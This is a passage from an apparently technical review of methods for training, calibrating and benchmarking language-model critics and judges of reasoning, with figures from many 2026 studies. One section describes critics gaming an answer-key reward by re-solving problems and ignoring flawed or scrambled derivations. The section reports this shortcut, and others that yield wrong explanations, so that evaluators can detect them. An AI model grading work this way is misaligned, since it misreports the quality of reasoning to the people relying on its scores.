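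The quantity that drives a reviewer's training is

$$A = 2\,(R_{\text{acc}} - \text{acc}_G) + R_{\text{len}}$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the reviewer's answer is right and 0 otherwise, $\text{acc}_G$ is the share of the first three answers that were right, and $R_{\text{len}}$ is a small adjustment between −0.5 and 0.5 that favours short correct answers. Suppose one of the three answers was right. Leaving length aside, a right answer from the reviewer gives $2(1 - 1/3) = 1.33$ and a wrong one gives −0.67. If all three were wrong, the values are 2 and 0. If all three were right, they are 0 and −2.

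A reviewer thus gets the highest reward for being right when everyone else was wrong. But the reward for a right answer is always 2 higher than for a wrong one, because $\text{acc}_G$ depends only on the question and the first three answers and so shifts both rewards equally. In basic reinforcement learning theory, subtracting such a term changes how noisy learning is but not which behaviour is best. The formula may help in practice, but it gives the reviewer no goal beyond answering correctly.

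The results fit this reading. Six copies of the untrained model averaged 39.9% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, and six copies of the trained model in the same arrangement averaged 41.9%. Without the $\text{acc}_G$ term, the average was 41.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p = 0.095$).

Pulici and colleagues put more weight on how often reviewers corrected the first answers. The trained model had the highest rate of any they tested, at 19.6% of questions, but the untrained model reached 18.5% and another model with no training as a reviewer reached 19.3%. The measure also favours groups whose first answers are poor, because they leave more to correct. DeepScaleR, the most accurate model in the comparison, had the lowest rate.

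### Choosing between conflicting solutions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, trained a single model both to solve problems and to settle disagreements. Their method, Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, has the model write eight solutions to each question and keeps only the questions with both right and wrong solutions. It then picks two solutions, either at random or one with each of the two most common answers. The prompt presents one as the model's own earlier answer and the other as another agent's, and instructs the model to list the conflicts, find the faulty steps and either defend its answer or switch. The reward is +1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

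When the team chose two solutions by how common their answers were, they put them in random order. The most common answer is more often right, so the model could have learned to prefer one position if the order had been fixed. The same precaution makes sense for any critic that compares two solutions.

The team tested the method by having five copies of a model answer, read each other's solutions, answer again and vote. After this debate, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with the method averaged 61.6% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.6% for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Part of the gain came from better first answers, since a vote before any debate gave 56.7% compared with 54.2%. The rest came from the debate, which added 4.9 points for the new model but slightly lowered the ordinary model's accuracy.

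Only one of their tests measured the quality of the critiques themselves. A language model scored critiques written by the 4-billion-parameter version on four criteria, for a maximum of 9 points. The average rose from 3.171 with ordinary training to 3.738. Most of that gain came from pointing to specific steps and engaging with the other solution. Less than a fifth came from the score for correctness, which rose from 0.777 to 0.878 out of 3, so much of the criticism was apparently still wrong.

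Long, wrong solutions could still win a debate. In one example, five copies of the model simplified $(-k+4) + (-2+3k)$, which is $2k+2$. One copy gave only the coefficient of $k$, and more copies switched to that answer over the next rounds. The wrong responses were much longer than the right ones, and Liu and colleagues suspect that their faulty reasoning dominated the shared discussion.

The results of both methods are mainly evidence that training on disagreement produces better answers. The model never scores the solutions it reads in either method, so the results don't show whether it would rank other people's reasoning well or report calibrated confidence in it. A direct test would have the trained model estimate the probability that each solution in a fixed set is correct, and compare its AUROC and Brier score with those of the model before training.

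### Right answers from flawed reasoning

Even an answer key without errors gives full credit to mistakes that happen to produce the right answer, such as crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. To estimate how common these mistakes are, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, collected 2,500 questions in science, mathematics and engineering, had a range of models answer them, and had people check the derivations. In 17% of the responses, the answer was right but the derivation was flawed. If, say, 60% of all the responses had right answers, more than a quarter of those answers would rest on flawed reasoning, and a critic trained on the key would learn to score all of that reasoning as good.

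Such errors also affect what models learn. In training, Wang and colleagues rewarded one model for every right answer and another only for right answers whose derivations a language model judged sound. The second model scored 7 to 9 points higher on three sets of competition problems.

Judging derivations is harder than checking answers. The team built a test from responses that a strong model had judged inconsistently, and 18 experts labeled them. CompassVerifier-32B, a model trained to compare answers with a key, judged the final answer correctly 89% of the time but the whole solution only 73% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 88% and 77% on the same two tasks when it answered directly, and 91% and 87% when it reasoned at length first. Written reasoning helped far more here than with the philosophical critiques in LMCA, perhaps because a model can check a derivation line by line.

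A critic trained with an answer key can also take the shortcut of solving the problem itself and checking whether the answers match. This can earn nearly the full reward without any attention to the argument. Models already do this without such training. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes a model that had to grade a solution whose steps were scrambled. It solved the problem from scratch, confirmed the final answer and didn't penalise the scrambled steps. The shortcut is useless for a question like whether humans have free will, where there is no answer to match, so success on mathematics is little evidence of how a critic would do on philosophy.

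A critic's explanation can have the same problem, because the answer key covers only the verdict. In examples from *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), an untrained model correctly rejected a wrong solution, but its written feedback ended by saying the answer was correct. The Explanatory Verifier's reward likewise depends only on its two ratings, so its training doesn't directly penalise a bad explanation for an accurate rating.

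Asking the model for a separate score for its reasoning doesn't help if the label is still the final answer. Lee and Lee tried this in their variant of RLCR. Their reward penalises any gap between the model's confidence in its answer and its confidence in its reasoning when the answer is right, and any confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. The confidence in the reasoning that earns the most reward on average therefore depends only on how likely the answer is to be right, so a lucky guess teaches the model to trust the reasoning behind it.

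Labels like those in *PRIME* can be used to test whether a critic judges more than the final answer. A team could take only solutions with right answers and measure how often the critic scores a sound derivation above a flawed one (the AUROC). A critic that only solves the problem and compares answers would have an AUROC of about 0.5.

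## Calibrating the scores

The right reward can teach a model calibration during training. A team can also calibrate a finished critic afterwards, and if the critic already ranks reasoning fairly well, this takes little work:

1. Ask the critic a question with fixed options, such as whether an answer is correct or incorrect, and read the probability of each option in a single pass.
2. Ask again with the options in reverse order and average the two results.
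3. Fit a two-parameter correction on labelled examples that the critic hasn't trained on.
4. Check the corrected scores on fresh examples about different questions.

The second step cancels a preference for one position. Suppose a judge gives 80% to whichever debater is listed first. Debater A gets 80% in one order and 20% in the other, which averages to 50%. That is the right score, because the judge's answers don't depend on who is right. The average would also be close to 50% when Khan and colleagues' overconfident judge reversed its verdict after a swap. A critic that rates a single critique with a digit has no options to swap, so this step doesn't apply.

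The best place to read the probability differed between two studies. For Arnesen and colleagues' trained debate judge, the probabilities of the debaters' names worked better than the written percentages. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found the opposite when GPT-5 compared pairs of chatbot answers. Asking for a probability gave an average calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for the token probabilities. A correction would change both errors, so a team should fit one to each kind of score and keep whichever has the lower Brier score on fresh data.

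### Platt scaling

The usual two-parameter correction is Platt scaling. It converts the raw score $p$ to log-odds, $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, multiplies by $a$, adds $b$ and converts the result back to a probability:

$$r = \sigma\bigl(a \cdot \text{logit}(p) + b\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A value of $a$ between 0 and 1 makes scores less extreme, which suits an overconfident critic. A negative $b$ lowers every score, which suits a critic that approves too often. Fitting chooses the $a$ and $b$ that give the labels the highest probability, so it uses the logarithmic scoring rule.

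Suppose the fit gives $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.4$. A raw score of 0.90 has log-odds of 2.20. Half of that is 1.10, subtracting 0.4 leaves 0.70, and converting back to a probability gives 0.67.

| Raw score | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected score | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The correction lowers the raw score of 0.60 to below 0.5, so the verdict on that argument changes from "sound" to "unsound". A correction can therefore change a critic's accuracy.

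More flexible corrections exist, but they need more data. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared several of them on the combined scores of language-model judges and found Platt scaling the most robust default. Isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function, overfitted the calibration examples when the scores took only a few distinct values. Temperature scaling is simpler than Platt scaling because it keeps $a$ and drops $b$. It always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct a critic that scores too high across the whole scale. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) found it inadequate for models that score the steps of mathematical solutions.

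### Why a correction can't repair a ranking

As long as $a$ is positive, a higher raw score gives a higher corrected score. If a critic gives the mistaken Aunt Dahlia critique 0.90 and the good one 0.80, the correction above turns these into 0.67 and 0.57, so the mistaken critique still scores higher. The correction preserves the order of every pair, so it changes neither AUROC nor LMCA's ranking error.

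*The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) and *proxymate* (2026) both prove this for AUROC. *proxymate* adds that a staircase correction can change the AUROC by creating ties between different scores. It recommends retraining a critic that ranks badly, giving it new information, or replacing it.

It therefore makes sense to test the ranking among answers to the same question before calibrating. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the highest-scored answer to each prompt gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that always picking the best answer would have given. Most of the variation in scores was between prompts, so a judge could raise its overall correlation by predicting which prompts tend to get poor answers. LMCA's ranking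 error avoids this problem by comparing only critiques of the same position.

### A decision model and its twin

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested the whole procedure on mathematics. Their company, FuturixAI, had built a "decision model" from Qwen3.8-27B. A language model's final layer normally gives a probability for every possible next token. The decision model replaces that layer with a trained readout, which uses the model's last internal state to give a probability for each of up to 255 named options. FuturixAI trained it for general decision making, not on debates or on data for reward models. The company has an interest in the result, though it has released the model for others to test.

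Agnihotri and Kapoor gave the model a problem and a solution and asked whether the final answer was correct. They asked the question in both orders and fitted Platt scaling on 1,024 labelled solutions from four other language models.

The most useful control was an ordinary judge with the same 27-billion-parameter backbone, prompt, averaging and labels as the decision model. It differed only in using the next-token probabilities of the option letters. The fits were $a = 1.036$, $b = -0.556$ for the decision model and $a = 0.718$, $b = -0.799$ for the ordinary judge. A raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.85 for the decision model and 0.69 for the ordinary judge, so the ordinary judge's high scores were much more inflated.

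They also compared the two on fixed sets of answers, along with an 8-billion-parameter reward model that had learned from 26 million human or AI preferences between answers. Each method got the same 100 labels for its correction, and the comparison used 20 random splits of the data. These are the averages on PPE, a benchmark of model answers in five subjects, including mathematics and code:

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
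|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model | 0.058 | 0.809 | 0.184 |
| Ordinary judge, same backbone | 0.059 | 0.709 | 0.222 |
| Reward model | 0.073 | 0.708 | 0.217 |

After correction, the first two methods have almost the same calibration error. The decision model still has a better Brier score because it is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, an ability the correction couldn't give the ordinary judge. More labels didn't help much either, since the decision model with no labels beat the other two methods with 1,600 labels. But the reward model did best on two benchmarks made of preference pairs, the format it was trained on.

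The new readout accounts for only about half of the decision model's advantage over the ordinary model. When Agnihotri and Kapoor used 1,600 labels to train a fresh readout on the ordinary model's internal state, that model's Brier score on PPE improved from 0.217 to 0.198. A fresh readout on the decision model got 0.177. The rest of the advantage came from what FuturixAI's training had changed inside the model. A team with an open model and enough labels could get the readout's share of the improvement by training its own readout.

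Averaging over the two orders mattered much more for the ordinary judge than for the decision model. Without it, the judge's accuracy fell by 5.4 points on PPE and 8.8 points on another benchmark, while the decision model's fell by at most 0.8 points.

### Finding the first mistake

A critic can judge a final answer by solving the problem itself, so Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested whether the decision model could find the first wrong step in a solution. On ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematical solutions with human labels, the decision model had an F1 score of 0.772. F1 is high only if a model both finds the errors in flawed solutions and accepts the sound ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a dedicated step-scoring model, scored 0.722, and the ordinary judge scored 0.682. The dedicated model is about a quarter of the decision model's size, and Agnihotri and Kapoor expect a 72-billion-parameter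 version to do better.

Another check of the flagged steps used 800 failed solutions. The model that wrote them retried each one four times from just before the flagged step and four times from just after it. It succeeded in 13.3% of attempts from before the step and 6.9% from after it. With a randomly chosen step, there was no drop (9.1% before and 9.7% after). Many of the solutions therefore seem to have gone wrong at the flagged steps.

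### The score as a reward

Agnihotri and Kapoor then used the corrected probability as the reward for training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to solve mathematics problems. A model's writing changes during training, so scores calibrated at the start may not stay calibrated. Over the 25,600 solutions Qwen3-1.7B wrote during training, the decision model had a calibration error of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.141 and 0.106 for the ordinary judge. Neither judge was given the answer key, which was used only to evaluate them.

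The table shows the small model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, after 100 steps of training with each reward.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Decision model | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random reward serves as a control because earlier work found that Qwen models can improve even with random rewards. Here it added only 0.65 points, so the decision model's reward accounts for most of the improvement, and that reward worked about as well as the answer key.

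The evidence that better calibration helped is weaker. The decision model's lead of 1.3 points over the ordinary judge isn't statistically significant ($p = 0.16$), and testing one version of the small model twice gave results almost a point apart. The training method, GRPO, also makes little use of calibration. It compares scores within a group of eight solutions, so a judge that scores all eight too low by the same amount gives the same training signal as a calibrated one. In 57% of the groups, the eight solutions were all right or all wrong, so neither judge could provide much useful signal. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained one small model once with each reward, and they make no claim about which judge trains a better model.

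### Scores that were too high on hard problems

The scores became poorly calibrated when training used only the 1,758 hard problems that the small model had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The decision model's mean score was 0.28, but only 17% of the solutions were correct. Its calibration error was 0.11, equal to the gap between those two averages, so the scores were too high almost everywhere on the scale. Its ranking of solutions worsened less, with an AUROC of 0.89 compared with 0.956 on the full set. After this training, the small model reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% when the reward came from the answer key. That gap could be noise, but the small model's accuracy on the training problems was also lower.

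On the full set of problems, the same judge's average scores were too low, by 4 to 6 points relative to the true accuracy. The mix of right and wrong answers probably explains both errors. Of the solutions used to fit the correction, 36% were correct, and the fitted value of $b$ reflects that share. The scores are therefore too low on a set where more solutions are correct and too high where fewer are. If only the share of correct solutions had changed, from 36% to 17%, $b$ should have been lower by about 1, and a solution that scored 0.50 should have scored 0.27. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting on about a hundred labelled solutions to hard problems but haven't tried it.

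The correction fitted on mathematics reduced the decision model's calibration error in all four other subjects, though on code the error fell only from 0.162 to 0.142. Refitting the correction on 100 labelled code answers lowered the error on code to 0.090. For the ordinary judge, the mathematics correction made calibration worse in all four subjects, and on instruction following the error rose from 0.199 to 0.300.

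### Checking by difficulty and source

It is best to check calibration separately for easy and hard questions, and for each source of the reasoning, because an overall check can miss large errors that cancel out. Suppose a judge gives the side it favours a 0.7 probability of being right in each of 100 easy and 100 hard debates, and is right in 85 of the easy ones and 55 of the hard ones. It is right 70% of the time overall, so it looks perfectly calibrated, but its score is 15 percentage points too low for the easy debates and 15 too high for the hard ones.

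Park and colleagues found errors of this kind in models that score unfinished solutions by estimating how likely the solver is to reach the right answer from the current step. The estimates were often too high, especially for weaker solvers and harder problems. This isn't surprising, because the chance of success depends on the solver, and the scoring model isn't given information about the solver. A critic of finished arguments doesn't have to predict what comes next, but it can still score one kind of author's arguments too highly. The critic in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* did this with arguments by language models before it was trained.

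Each group needs enough examples to estimate its share of correct answers. With 100 independent examples, the standard error of that estimate is at most 5 points, so a gap like the 11 points on hard problems would be noticeable but a gap of 3 would not. Several solutions to the same question provide less information than the same number of solutions to different questions.

A team can also correct each group separately. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats a judge's preference for the first answer, for longer answers or for answers from its own model family as miscalibration within a group. Its correction uses the judge's score and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ to search for groups where the scores are off. On five datasets of human preferences, it left smaller errors than a single overall correction in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias. Its median reduction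 in position bias was 64%, compared with at most 36% for four existing methods, including averaging over both orders. Averaging makes a score independent of the order, but the score can still be too high.

This correction uses more than the score, so it can change the ranking. The judge's accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 points. But the correction needs a lot of data. The largest remaining position error was 2.8% on a dataset of 73,900 comparisons and 13.4% on one of 709. Most projects that rely on expert ratings have datasets closer to the smaller size.

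Group corrections are also risky when authorship predicts quality, as it does in LMCA. A correction that used authorship would lower the scores of all model-written critiques, including the good ones. This would improve calibration on LMCA, but the correction would fail once models wrote better critiques. It is safer to use authorship only to check the scores.

### Calibration without an answer key

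Philosophical arguments have no answer key, so the best available target is an expert's rating. Platt scaling still works with such ratings, because if an expert gave a critique 0.35, the fit can treat it as 35% of a "sound" label and 65% of an "unsound" one. The expected penalty is then lowest when the corrected score equals the average expert rating of critiques with that raw score. The fit could also undo some of the distortion from the bell-curve targets in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which pull scores away from both ends of the scale.

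Measuring the result is harder because, as Cooper and colleagues warn, squared error rewards middling scores. In their example, every expert rating is 0 or 1 and a model gets 80% of them right. If it answers 0 or 1, its squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.17 instead of 0 and 0.83 instead of 1, the error falls to 0.16, although it understands the arguments no better.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is for. It is misleading when comparing models, because a more cautious model can rank higher without having better judgment. But a calibrated critic should be cautious. If the model's mistakes are spread evenly, the critiques it classifies as good have an average expert rating of 0.8, so 0.83 is close to the right score and 1 is far too high.

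Their second warning is that a critic can score better than another just because its outputs happen to be closer to the average rating. Suppose two critics ignore the arguments, and one always outputs 0.3 while the other always outputs 0.6. If the average rating is exactly 0.3, the second critic's mean squared error is higher by $0.3^2 = 0.09$. The first critic is also perfectly calibrated, but its only advantage is that its constant matches the dataset's average. Fitting the same kind of correction to both critics, with the same labelled examples, removes this advantage because the fit moves each constant to the average.

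Cooper and colleagues similarly suggest adjusting models' scores before comparing them, so that their distribution roughly matches that of the human ratings. This makes the comparison fairer but doesn't calibrate the scores. Suppose a critic reaches the ceiling that Epoch AI gives for LMCA, a correlation of 0.85, and its scores have the same average (0.3) and spread as the ratings. If the relationship is linear, the critiques it scores at 0.9 have an average expert rating of only $0.3 + 0.85 \times 0.6 = 0.81$. For a critic with a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 0.60. A calibrated critic's scores must vary less than the experts' ratings, and the weaker the critic, the less they should vary.

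A team can also turn ratings into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expert would rate one critique above another. The critic then gives a probability, so ECE, the Brier score and ordinary Platt scaling all apply. Like the ranking error, though, this comparison doesn't show whether the better critique is any good.

An expert working at the pace of LMCA's raters could label 100 short critiques in 8 to 25 hours. Agnihotri and Kapoor's results suggest that 100 labels can be enough to fit two parameters, though nobody has reported testing this on philosophical arguments. Checking several groups would take more labels. The ratings should come from several people if possible, because a correction fitted to one strict expert would make the critic's scores too low by everyone else's standards.

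## Comparing the trained critic with a general-purpose model

Prompting a general-purpose model takes little work, so a trained critic has to be better or cheaper to justify the ratings and training it needs. The results so far are mixed. Training on expert ratings closed only about half of Qwen's gap to Opus 4.8, and training on human verdicts corrected faults in GPT-4-Turbo that a newer model may not have.

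### Setting up a fair comparison

A trained critic usually differs from a frontier model in several ways at once, including its base model, its prompt and how long it may reason. A single comparison can't separate these, so a team needs at least four:

| Compare the trained critic with | To find out |
|---|---|
| The same base model with the same prompt | How much training changed |
| The same base model with the full rubric and rated examples in its prompt | How much of that change a better prompt could have produced |
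| The best general model with its best prompt and time to reason | Whether the critic is more accurate than the alternative |
| The same general model in a single pass | Whether the critic is more accurate at a similar cost |

The best prompt depends on the model, so the team should choose one for each model, using examples outside the test set. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested five kinds of prompt on 37 models, mostly for spotting harmful or undesirable output. Models with at least 32 billion parameters did best with the more elaborate prompts, especially one that guided the judgment step by step. Most smaller models did better with simpler prompts. Asking a model to review its own first verdict worsened results for nearly every combination of model and prompt.

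A prompt can also contain expert ratings. To rate a new critique with a model, Cooper and colleagues give it the LMCA rubric and the position's existing critiques with their ratings, and they find the results fairly accurate. This is a strong baseline, but it gives the general-purpose model rated critiques of the test position that a critic trained on other positions has never seen. For a fair comparison, the examples in the prompt should come from the critic's training set.

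Both models should also get the same labelled examples for calibrating their scores. Otherwise the critic may have a better Brier score than the general model just because its scores were calibrated. If the task is to choose between two arguments, each model should see every pair in both orders.

The test questions should be new to the critic, and some of the arguments should come from people or models that aren't in its training set. A team can hold out all the arguments by one person or model, preferably a model newer than any in the training set. This shows how the critic will do on text from models built after it was trained.

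The comparison should include the compute used per score, because the differences can be large. The trained Qwen critic reads each argument once, while in the same experiment Opus 4.8 rated each argument three times, with time to reason.

### General models on LMCA

General models have been getting steadily better at rating arguments. Cooper and colleagues track their progress with the Conceptual Reasoning Index, a weighted average of three benchmarks. LMCA counts for 60%. ACCoRD, which checks whether a model's probabilities and preferences are logically consistent, and DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, count for 20% each. A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing.

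Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the index on 10 August 2026 with 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. The index's estimated ceiling is about 91, because noise in the expert ratings limits LMCA to about 85, and $0.6 \times 85 + 0.4 \times 100 = 91$. Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA to reach 73.6, even if its scores on the other two benchmarks were perfect. Cooper and colleagues say the best LMCA score is still well below the ceiling.

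Scores on the index have risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024, with no sign of flattening. Cooper and colleagues extend the trend to estimate loosely that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027. A trained critic's performance stays fixed, so if it trails the best general model now, it will probably trail the next one by more unless the team retrains it on a better base model.

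The model that leads on other benchmarks may not be the best at scoring reasoning. Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's top model on many other benchmarks but scored below Opus 5 on the index, even though Opus 5 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. A team should therefore try several general models, including any released since August.

Epoch AI notes that each model in these standings ran with the maximum available reasoning effort and token limit, which is expensive. The results don't show how well the same models would do in a quick single pass, which a team might have to use to score thousands of arguments.

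The standings also don't show how far the trained Qwen critic is from the ceiling, because LMCA's published scores are correlations, while the critic's results are ranking errors on particular sets of critiques. Computing correlations for both the critic and a current leader on the critic's test critiques would answer this question without new ratings.

### Prompted models as judges of debaters

Two experiments from 2026 used a prompted GPT-5-mini, with no training for the task, to score what debaters wrote. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-4o-mini debate an essay's quality. The Constructor argued for a range of scores, and the Auditor attacked the Constructor's reading of the essay. GPT-5-mini then rated each speech from 1 to 3 on following instructions, justifying claims and citing specific evidence. A severe failure, such as invented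 evidence, reduced the total to 0.

The experiment tested whether the debaters' own confidence, meaning the probabilities they gave to the words they wrote, predicted these ratings. If confidence predicted quality well, a team could score debates with almost no extra computation. The average correlation was 0.335 for the Constructor but only 0.177 for the Auditor. Confidence was better at identifying speeches with severe failures, with an AUROC of 0.80 for the Constructor and 0.63 for the Auditor.

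These figures are probably too high, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of measuring confidence and reported the strongest result for each rating. Even so, confidence worked worst for the Auditor, whose speeches most resemble the critiques in LMCA. Good objections can be less predictable than a standard defence, so a debater may give low probabilities to the words of a sound objection.

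The experiment doesn't show how good GPT-5-mini is as a critic, since no human rated the speeches. A low correlation between the debaters' confidence and GPT-5-mini's ratings could mean that either one is a poor guide to quality. Having people rate even a hundred speeches would help show which.

In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026) checked a prompted judge against known answers. Groups of three, five or seven models answered a question and gave their reasons. If they all agreed after the first round, the debate ended. Otherwise, GPT-5-mini scored each debater from 0 to 5 on eight qualities, including logical structure, factual grounding and handling of counterarguments. Each answer got the average score of the debaters who proposed it. After a second round, GPT-5-mini scored the debaters again, and an answer won if it scored highest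 both times. If no answer did, a majority vote decided.

The table shows accuracy with five debaters on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, averaged over five runs.

| Debaters | One model alone | Majority vote | With GPT-5-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 55.0% | 60.0% | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.4% | 72.8% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6% | 76.2% | 77.4% |
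| GPT-5-mini | 90.8% | 90.8% | 91.0% |

The judge helped the weakest debaters a lot and the others hardly at all, which may be because it knew the answers. GPT-5-mini alone gets 90.8% of these questions right, and a debater who states something false should lose points for factual grounding. When the debaters know as much as the judge, it has to rely on the quality of the reasoning. In that case it added 0.2 points, which is well within the noise for 100 questions.

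A team that has GPT-5-mini would also get much better results by asking it the question directly than by having it judge a debate between copies of Phi-4-mini. The judge could choose only among the debaters' answers and had no chance to correct a mistake they all made in the first round. On questions about legal contracts, GPT-5-mini alone was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 79.8% when five copies debated under a judge.

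Both experiments show that detailed scores are easy to get from a prompted model. But neither compares those scores with an expert's ratings or with a trained critic's, so they provide little evidence about whether training is worthwhile.

### The mixed record of specialised judges

Companies and researchers have released many models trained as judges, mostly for comparing chatbot answers. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them against four general models on four benchmarks. The best general model was a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. It beat all eight specialised judges on three benchmarks. On the fourth, RewardBench, three specialised judges beat it by less than a point.

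Qian and colleagues then trained their own judge, which did better. Its training data came from panels of models that discussed which of two chatbot answers was better. In one example, a user asks how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if 5 shirts take 4 hours. Both answers say 16 hours, which is wrong because the shirts dry at the same time. One panel member prefers the second answer because it is clearer. Another calls a tie because both are wrong, and a third calls a tie because it thinks both are good. The first member still disagrees after the discussion, and a final judge decides on a tie because both answers are wrong.

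The team kept about 8,500 of these discussions, all of which ended in the same verdict a human had given. They trained a single model, Qwen3-14B, to write the whole discussion by itself. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct verdicts, with partial credit if the imagined panel had been right at an earlier stage. It also rewarded changes of mind that led to the right verdict and penalised discussions in which a correct majority was persuaded to abandon its view.

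| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier specialised judge on each benchmark | 65.8% | 90.5% | 79.8% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B | 67.1% | 89.9% | 85.2% | 42.9% |
| JudgePanel, 14B | 74.5% | 91.3% | 87.5% | 45.6% |

Before training, the critic's base model, Qwen3-14B, scored 86.2% on RewardBench and 72.3% on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle differences in content. Training raised these scores by 5 and 15 points. Most of the improvement on RM-Bench depended on written reasoning. Fine-tuning on the human labels alone raised that score by only 4 points. Fine-tuning on the panel discussions raised it by 11.5, and reinforcement learning added the rest of the 15-point gain.

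This suggests that a team with expert ratings but no written explanations may get only part of the possible gain by training a critic on the ratings alone. The comparison used chatbot answers, though, and written reasoning had much less effect on Qwen's ratings of philosophical critiques.

JudgePanel's advantage over general models is less certain than the table suggests, because the comparison includes no general model larger than 70 billion parameters. A prompted panel of separate models, with 260 billion parameters in total, scored 94.5% on RewardBench, 3 points higher than JudgePanel, but it took 2.9 minutes to judge 100 cases, while JudgePanel took 1.5.

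Biskupski and Kleber reached a more negative conclusion about specialised models. All five that they tested had a lower average F1 score than Qwen2.5 7B, a general model that they gave a basic prompt. Four of the five were safety filters, which companies train to detect particular kinds of harmful content. They tested the filters on six kinds of judgment, all about undesirable content, and two of the filters, both versions of ShieldGemma, were close to random guessing. The fifth model, Prometheus 2, also had to judge whether two statements were similar and whether an answer was true.

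But this is weak evidence about critics of reasoning. Most of the tasks had little to do with reasoning, and Prometheus 2 was the only one of the five that its developers had trained to follow custom criteria. Biskupski and Kleber suspect that it did badly because it had not learned to give yes-or-no verdicts or had no reference answers. One person labelled all the examples, and some categories had fewer than 60.

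Specialised training still helped on the tasks it was meant for. Granite 3 Guardian, another of the filters, beat Qwen2.5 7B on four of the six kinds of judgment tested. Biskupski and Kleber conclude that such models work within their intended use but adapt poorly to custom criteria, such as whether a text could harm a brand's reputation.

These results are consistent with large gains from training. Training makes a model better than its own base at the task in the training data, but whether it beats a different general-purpose model depends on how good that model is and how closely the new task resembles the training task. A judge trained from an old or small base can therefore be much better than its base and still lose to DeepSeek-R1.

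Qian and colleagues used 200 to 500 labelled examples from related data to adapt JudgePanel to each benchmark, which raised its accuracy by 1.1 to 3.5 points. A team that changes its rubric could try adapting its critic this way before collecting a full new dataset.

### How long a trained judge stays useful

Even if the criteria stay the same, the models that write the arguments change, because companies keep releasing better ones. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures how this affects a judge that picks the better of two solutions. The test uses olympiad-style mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR dataset and multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro.

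The researchers first sorted nine open models into two groups by how often they answered correctly. The weaker, mostly older models solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems, and the stronger, mostly newer ones solved 42% to 50%. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the researchers paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model so that a judge couldn't pick the right answer by recognising the better model's style.

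They then trained judges from three base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. GPT-4o judged the training pairs and explained its verdicts, some of which were wrong. The researchers used these explanations in three ways:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* teaches the judge to imitate GPT-4o's correct judgments.
- *DPO* teaches it to prefer a correct judgment over an incorrect one for the same pair.
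- *The combined recipe* does both at once.

For each base model and recipe, they trained one judge on the weaker models' answers and another on the stronger models' answers, with about 70,000 mathematics pairs each. No judge trained on answers from its own base model. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge chose the right solution in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. These are the results for the combined recipe on mathematics problems that the judges hadn't seen:

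| Base model | Judge's training data | Accuracy on weaker models' answers | Accuracy on stronger models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| | Weaker models' answers | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| | Stronger models' answers | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | None | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| | Weaker models' answers | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| | Stronger models' answers | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | None | 40.8% | 38.0% |
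| | Weaker models' answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| | Stronger models' answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Every judge trained on weaker models' answers did worse on stronger models' answers. On mathematics, the drops ranged from 0.9 to 6.2 points across all three base models and all three recipes. The drops on MMLU-Pro were smaller.

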